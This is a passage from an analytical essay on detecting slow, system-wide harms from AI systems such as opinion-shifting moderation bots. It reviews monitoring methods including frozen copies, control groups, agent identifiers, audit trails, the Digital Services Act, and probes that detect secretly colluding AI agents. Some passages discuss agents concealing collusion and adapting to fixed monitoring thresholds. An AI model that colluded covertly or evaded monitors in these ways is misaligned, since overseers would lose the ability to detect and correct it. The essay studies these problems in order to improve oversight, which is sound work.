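Resistance may come too late or achieve little, and Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Christiano's scenario also allows for popular movements and explains why they might fail. The objection is still serious for any account in which the harm is visible, because people can protest long before the statistics are conclusive. But it has little force for the moderation bots, whose daily effect is too small for anyone to protest about.

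Uneven adoption could help monitors. If one country adopts a system five years after another, researchers can compare the two countries, as long as the effects do not cross the border. They can no longer make this comparison once the whole world uses the same few models.

Kasirzadeh anticipates two further objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of disruption from COVID-19 showed. But the world recovered from that disruption, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that they are irreversible. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching each sector and sharing their findings. This argument shows that such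 a system is needed, but not that it would work.

### Warnings before a tipping point

Kasirzadeh's collapse involves a *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which a small push moves a system into a different state. Ecologists have studied such changes in lakes that turn from clear to murky. In a 2009 review in *Nature*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues explained why some systems show a warning sign as they approach the threshold: they recover more slowly from small disturbances.

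Let *y* be a system's distance from its normal level. If a fraction *a* of any disturbance remains the next day, then

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *ay*ₜ + new noise.

The *autocorrelation*, which measures how closely each day's reading resembles the previous one, equals *a*. If the new noise has variance *σ*², the variance of *y* is *σ*²/(1 − *a*²), because each day's noise adds to what remains of earlier disturbances. Suppose the share of each disturbance that remains the next day rises from half to 95 per cent. The autocorrelation then rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and the variance increases nearly eightfold, although the average level may not change.

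In 2011 the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported an experiment in which they gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years, shifting its food web from one state to another. They used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the shift was complete.

These signals are less useful for detecting the kind of change the moderation bots cause. A constant push moves opinion without bringing it closer to a threshold, so there is no reason to expect either measure to rise. If the bots steer opinion towards a target and correct deviations quickly, disturbances will fade faster than before and the system will look unusually stable.

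The signals can also fail when a threshold exists. A large shock may push a system past it before recovery has slowed noticeably. Conditions may change too fast for the system's behaviour to keep up, or observers may have too few readings. With ten annual surveys and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.27. Variance can also rise just because outside disturbances have grown. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues found in 2016 that share prices became more variable before major crashes but showed no increase in autocorrelation, which suggests these crashes were not tipping points of Scheffer's kind.

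Past successes may exaggerate how well warning signals predict collapse. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that researchers who examine only systems that have collapsed can find apparent warnings even where the collapse happened by chance. A fair test would also count the systems that showed the same signals and did not collapse.

People often rely on a less formal warning, a small accident that reveals a larger danger. Christiano points out that good maintenance can remove this warning. If engineers promptly fix every small failure, there may be no medium-sized one to persuade anyone that a larger problem exists.

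### When slowness favours each side

To correct a shift in time, people must detect it, agree on what to do and act before correction becomes impractical. If the growing quantity from the earlier table becomes impractical to correct once it has risen by 60 per cent, they have about two years when it grows by 2 per cent a month, and nearly eight years when it grows by 0.5 per cent a month.

If random variation fades and the response takes three years, slowness helps the monitors. The faster process reaches the limit before they finish responding. The slower one takes a year to detect and three more to respond to, which leaves almost four years before it reaches the limit.

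If random variation accumulates and the response takes only six months, slowness instead helps the process escape the monitors. Monitors detect the faster process after nine months and correct it with most of a year to spare. They need 12 years to detect the slower one, four years longer than they have. A comparison group exposed to the same random movements but not to the system could remove much of this disadvantage.

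Both calculations assume that correction gets harder only as the quantity grows, but it often gets harder simply because time passes, as companies dismiss staff and build other products on top of the system. If entrenchment takes five years however fast the drift is, a slower drift gives monitors a weaker signal and no more time to find it. They would do better to delay entrenchment, for instance by requiring operators to show every year that they can still run the service without the system.

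When everyone can see a change, detection takes almost no time, and the outcome depends on whether people can agree. More time should help them negotiate and learn from places that adopted AI earlier. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people also lose bargaining power each year, because the institutions they negotiate with depend on them less. In that case, slowness helps the public only if people organise while those institutions still depend on their work.

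## Ways to monitor the whole system

Companies and regulators could make premise 4 false by measuring the right aggregate variable against a fixed baseline and giving the result to somebody who can act on it. Some methods are cheap, and a single company could adopt them immediately. Others need records from many companies. Regulators have tried to obtain such records in American share trading and from Europe's largest online platforms, but progress has been slow in both cases.

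### Fixed baselines and frozen copies

The simplest measure is to record a fixed baseline. Before switching on the moderation bots, the social media company could survey a random sample of users on many subjects and permanently store the answers to compare with later surveys. It would have to run these surveys regularly, and its staff would have to spend time explaining harmless changes. If opinion moved, the company could not tell from the surveys whether the bots or an election had moved it.

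A frozen copy of the bots helps show whether a change in what they promote comes from the bots or from the news. The company keeps the first version and runs it on a sample of today's posts, without letting its decisions affect anybody. Since the old and new versions judge the same posts, the effect of the day's news largely cancels out. Suppose the old version promotes 50 per cent of one party's posts and the new version 50.5 per cent, and they disagree about only 2 per cent of posts. The difference reaches three standard errors after about 7,200 posts. If the versions had judged separate samples, each would have needed about 180,000.

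Comparing the bots with the frozen copy reveals changes in the bots but not in the users. It also misses any bias that was there from the start, because both versions share it. The frozen copy becomes less reliable over time, because after a few years the posts will include topics and slang that were not in its training data.

### Control groups

A company can measure an optimiser's effect on users by withholding it from some of them for years, as Twitter did with 1 per cent of its users. News reaches both groups, so comparing them removes most of the shared noise that makes opinion hard to monitor.

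Suppose a site with a million users keeps a random 10,000 of them on a feed that no bot optimises, and regularly surveys them and 10,000 of the other users. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone typically makes the two groups' averages differ by 20 × √(2/10,000), or 0.28 points. The company could therefore investigate only when the gap exceeds three times that. If bots shift opinion by 0.01 points a day, the expected gap reaches this threshold after 85 days. For a 90 per cent chance of the measured gap exceeding it, the company would have to wait about 121 days, by which time opinion would have moved 1.2 points. With only 1,000 people in each group, the wait would be about 383 days.

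The company gives up whatever the optimiser would have earned from the control group, and has to pay for the surveys. It also has to retain the group's members. If 3 per cent of them leave the site each month, fewer than 70 per cent remain after a year, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Any replacements will already have spent time on the optimised feed.

Control groups work least well when an effect spreads from person to person, because their members still read posts by people the bots have influenced. The company could reduce this problem by putting whole towns in the control group. But people in the same town tend to resemble one another, so each additional person provides less new information. If the 10,000 people in each group lived in 20 towns of 500, with a correlation of 0.01 between people in the same town, the 85 days would become about 208. Even then, the comparison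 would miss an effect that reached every town through national newspapers.

### Identifiers and correlated behaviour

When agents from several companies act on the same market or website, an investigator first has to know which actions came from which agents. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, which people dealing with the system could use to look up information such as whom to contact if something goes wrong. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues considered identifiers together with activity logs and real-time monitoring.

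Agent identifiers would help investigators detect slow drift mainly by letting them link separate records. They could check, for example, whether all the agents running on one model had shifted in the same direction. The researchers who studied German petrol stations lacked this information and had to guess which stations used pricing software. Identifiers require a register that many companies accept, and people who run open models on their own computers may not take part. Investigators also can't tell from an identifier alone how an agent is affecting people.

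Hammond and colleagues propose monitoring networks of agents for correlated behaviour. One simple way is to measure how much the bots' total tilt varies from day to day. With 1,000 bots, a correlation of only 0.01 between them makes this variance about eleven times what it would be if they acted independently, so a week of daily records would usually be enough to reveal it. The test can detect correlation that checking each bot separately would miss, but it also raises an alarm whenever the bots react to the same news. It misses a tilt that is identical in every bot and never changes, because a constant adds nothing to the variance.

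The Cooperative AI Foundation still calls for new research on how to prevent correlated failures, including those that arise when agents learn from data that other agents generated. It expects researchers to have difficulty producing results that apply to large networks of advanced agents.

### Fourteen years to build an audit trail

Pooling records across companies is possible, but the American experience suggests it takes a long time. Gensler (2023), who then chaired the SEC, recalled that regulators had no consolidated record of orders readily available during the 2010 flash crash. They did have separate records, including an audit trail for Nasdaq shares that the NASD had to build under its 1996 settlement with the SEC. Merging such sources was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), partly because some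 had no data field in common.

Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), to track orders in shares and options across all US exchanges and brokers. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. In July 2024, 14 years after the crash, the exchanges reported that the system was complete.

In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. One reason for the higher cost is that the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times the yearly volume planned for. Building it cost more than $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. The industry fought over who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal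 court struck down the funding plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025).

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and pay for it with money from Congress. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC considers the CAT necessary but thinks its 29 owners (the exchanges and the industry's own regulator) have made it difficult to run. In an August letter, SEC chairman Atkins wrote that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027 (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026).

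The CAT does help investigators. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* mentions that the SEC cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, in which a trader profits by trading ahead of somebody else's order. This is evidence that pooled records are useful once somebody has a suspicion, but not that anyone searches them for gradual changes. The CAT also leaves out futures, including the E-mini contracts in which the 2010 fall began.

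A recent cost-cutting measure makes the CAT less useful for detecting drift. In March 2026 the SEC allowed the operators to delete data more than three years old, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). A regulator who became suspicious in 2030 might have no detailed record from before 2027 to use as a baseline. Permanently keeping a random sample would be a cheap alternative to keeping everything. Sampling one event in a million would still preserve about 154 million events a year, but it would be better to sample whole orders so that investigators could follow each one from start to finish.

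### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers took much less time. US exchanges had introduced market-wide halts after the 1987 crash, but the fall in May 2010 was too small to trigger them. Regulators therefore approved tighter limits, which took effect in 2013. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, share trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. These limits are still in force and halted trading four times in March 2020.

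The exchanges need only one public index to apply this rule. It mainly harms people who urgently need to trade during a halt, and some traders may sell sooner because they fear one. But the baseline changes every day, so an index that fell 1 per cent a day for 50 trading days would lose about 40 per cent of its value without triggering a halt. Circuit breakers give people time to respond to a sudden failure, but they do not address premise 4.

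### What the Digital Services Act has shown so far

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their own risks each year and gives researchers two ways to obtain the platforms' data. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) explains that one covers public data and the other lets researchers approved by a regulator request internal records, such as logs of which posts people saw. An investigator could use those logs, which a platform would otherwise have little reason to release, to test whether the moderation bots favoured one party.

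The second route opened at the end of October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, but none had obtained any data. A team that applied on the first day described its rejection in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). After about 80 working days, it learned that its application had failed on five of seven points. On one of these, the regulator said the team had not sufficiently justified the data and the period it wanted.

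This requirement protects users' privacy, but it makes it harder to look for a shift that nobody has identified yet. Platforms also have to publish catalogues of their internal data so researchers know what exists. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reports that platforms update these catalogues from their own risk assessments. A catalogue may therefore omit data about a risk that the company has not considered. The platforms also supply the data themselves, and researchers have to check it against other evidence, such as advertising registers and court documents.

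The European Commission has shown some willingness to enforce data access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses the case.

The yearly risk assessments contain a lot of text but less measurement. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that child safety dominated the 2026 reports and that companies now consider generative AI in connection with all kinds of harm. Outside auditors sometimes disagree with a company, as when one rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents do not address whether the companies are keeping users safe.

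In September 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act. It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for very large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). The Act still applies to one service at a time, so nobody has to assess what several companies' agents do together.

### Markets designed for monitoring

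Designers could build a network around its monitors instead of adding monitors to an existing one. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes this for markets in which AI agents trade services. The researchers mainly worry that general intelligence could first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents, which people might not recognise immediately.

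The proposal has four layers: rules for the market, minimum standards for each agent, active monitoring and outside regulation. Every agent would have an identifier tied to a verified legal owner. The market would record transactions in a log whose entries can't be changed later. Circuit breakers would slow particular agents first and stop the whole market only if necessary.

Two of the proposals are especially relevant to gradual change. Tomašev and colleagues accept that collective abilities may grow continuously, without a clear moment when they cross a threshold, so they recommend monitoring trends as well. They also suggest charging agents for harm to shared resources. For example, an agent that added near-duplicate text to a shared database would pay a higher fee than one that added something new. Such a charge can discourage harms that are individually too small to set off an alarm,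 but only if someone has already worked out how to measure them.

Tomašev and colleagues also expect capable agents to adapt to any fixed threshold, so they want the conditions for intervention to vary and stay hidden from participants. Secrecy could help if agents deliberately conceal what they are doing. It doesn't help against unintended drift, which does not respond to the monitor, and it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the monitoring works.

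The proposal relies on several layers whose failures are largely unrelated. If four layers each missed a fifth of problems independently, together they would miss only 0.16 per cent. But if a tenth of problems affected a variable that no layer measured, the layers would miss at least 10 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues list indicators that include transaction rates, concentrations of computing power and sudden jumps in problem-solving ability. None of these would reveal a slow change in users' political views.

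The measures also have practical difficulties, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The market is safest when it is cut off from the outside world, but this makes it less useful, and moderation bots could not do their job in a market that is cut off. Whoever controls the central register and the power to stop trading could abuse them. Many of the measures do not yet exist in working form.

### Looking inside the agents

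Another approach examines the activity inside AI models instead of their messages. Oxford researchers trained simple programs, called probes, to recognise internal activity that accompanies collusion, then combined the results across a group of agents. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports tests on four families of open models. In one game with hidden cooperation, the best method for each family almost perfectly separated colluding groups from honest ones. The probes were less reliable in other unfamiliar situations.

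An AI monitor that read only the agents' conversation could not tell the two kinds of game apart. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it labelled every game as collusion.

Accurate probes could still produce mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of colluding groups and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. If one group in 10,000 colludes, only about one alarm in 100 will be genuine.

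The probes take fairly little compute, but running them requires access to the models' internals. A company has this access for its own models and for open ones, but usually not for a competitor's. The method is meant to detect concealment, where conversations look normal but at least some agents internally represent what they are doing. When drift is unintended, there may be no such representation to detect, because a bot that promotes angry posts for clicks need not represent the posts' effect on politics.

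### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Records detailed enough to trace every action can also expose the people behind the actions. The SEC dealt with this by removing names, addresses and other personal details from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), so its investigators still rely on older systems to identify people.

Monitoring an aggregate variable requires much less. In the control-group example, one person's answer can change an average of 10,000 by at most 0.01 points on the 100-point scale. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to a published figure so that nobody can infer much about any individual. If the company added noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 points to each average, the published figures could change the odds of any guess about one person's answer by only about a tenth. Detecting the shift would take about 104 days instead of 85. The protection weakens with each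 new figure, so the company would have to limit how often it published.

Companies also have a legitimate reason to withhold some data from competitors. Pooled prices could help sellers coordinate, as the cases of the Australian petrol retailers and RealPage suggest. A regulator could avoid much of this risk by receiving the records immediately but publishing them a year late. Year-old prices are of little use for matching a rival's price cut, but researchers studying changes over a decade can still use them.

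### Choosing what to watch

All these measures work better if somebody already knows which variable matters. If nobody does, monitors can watch thousands of variables at once, which delays detection less than one might expect. If the company tracked 10,000 variables in its control-group study, it would have to raise the threshold from three standard errors to about 5.1 to keep the same overall risk of a false alarm. It would then detect the political shift after about 146 days instead of 85.

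The harder problem is deciding which real differences are harmful. A ranked feed is supposed to change what people read, so hundreds of the 10,000 variables might differ between the groups. If 300 did, and each took two days to investigate, one analyst would need 600 working days to check them all. People who receive that many alarms are likely to start treating them as normal.

The company could also look for differences without first choosing a variable to measure. It would train a program to guess from users' writing whether they belong to the control group, then test it on users it had not seen before. If the groups did not differ, the program would be right about half the time. A success rate of 51 per cent would stand out from chance after about 22,500 guesses. But the program might succeed merely because the two groups had read about different football matches, so somebody would still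 have to find out what caused the difference.

No test can find a change in something that nobody recorded. Companies could store samples of posts, ask users open-ended questions, and let outsiders search the results, so that people can later investigate questions nobody has thought of yet. Christie and Schultz used old quotes, which nobody had collected for that purpose, to discover that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding odd eighths. An archive still reflects the interests of whoever made it. The photographs from Key West show the size of the fish that tourists caught, but not how long they spent catching them.
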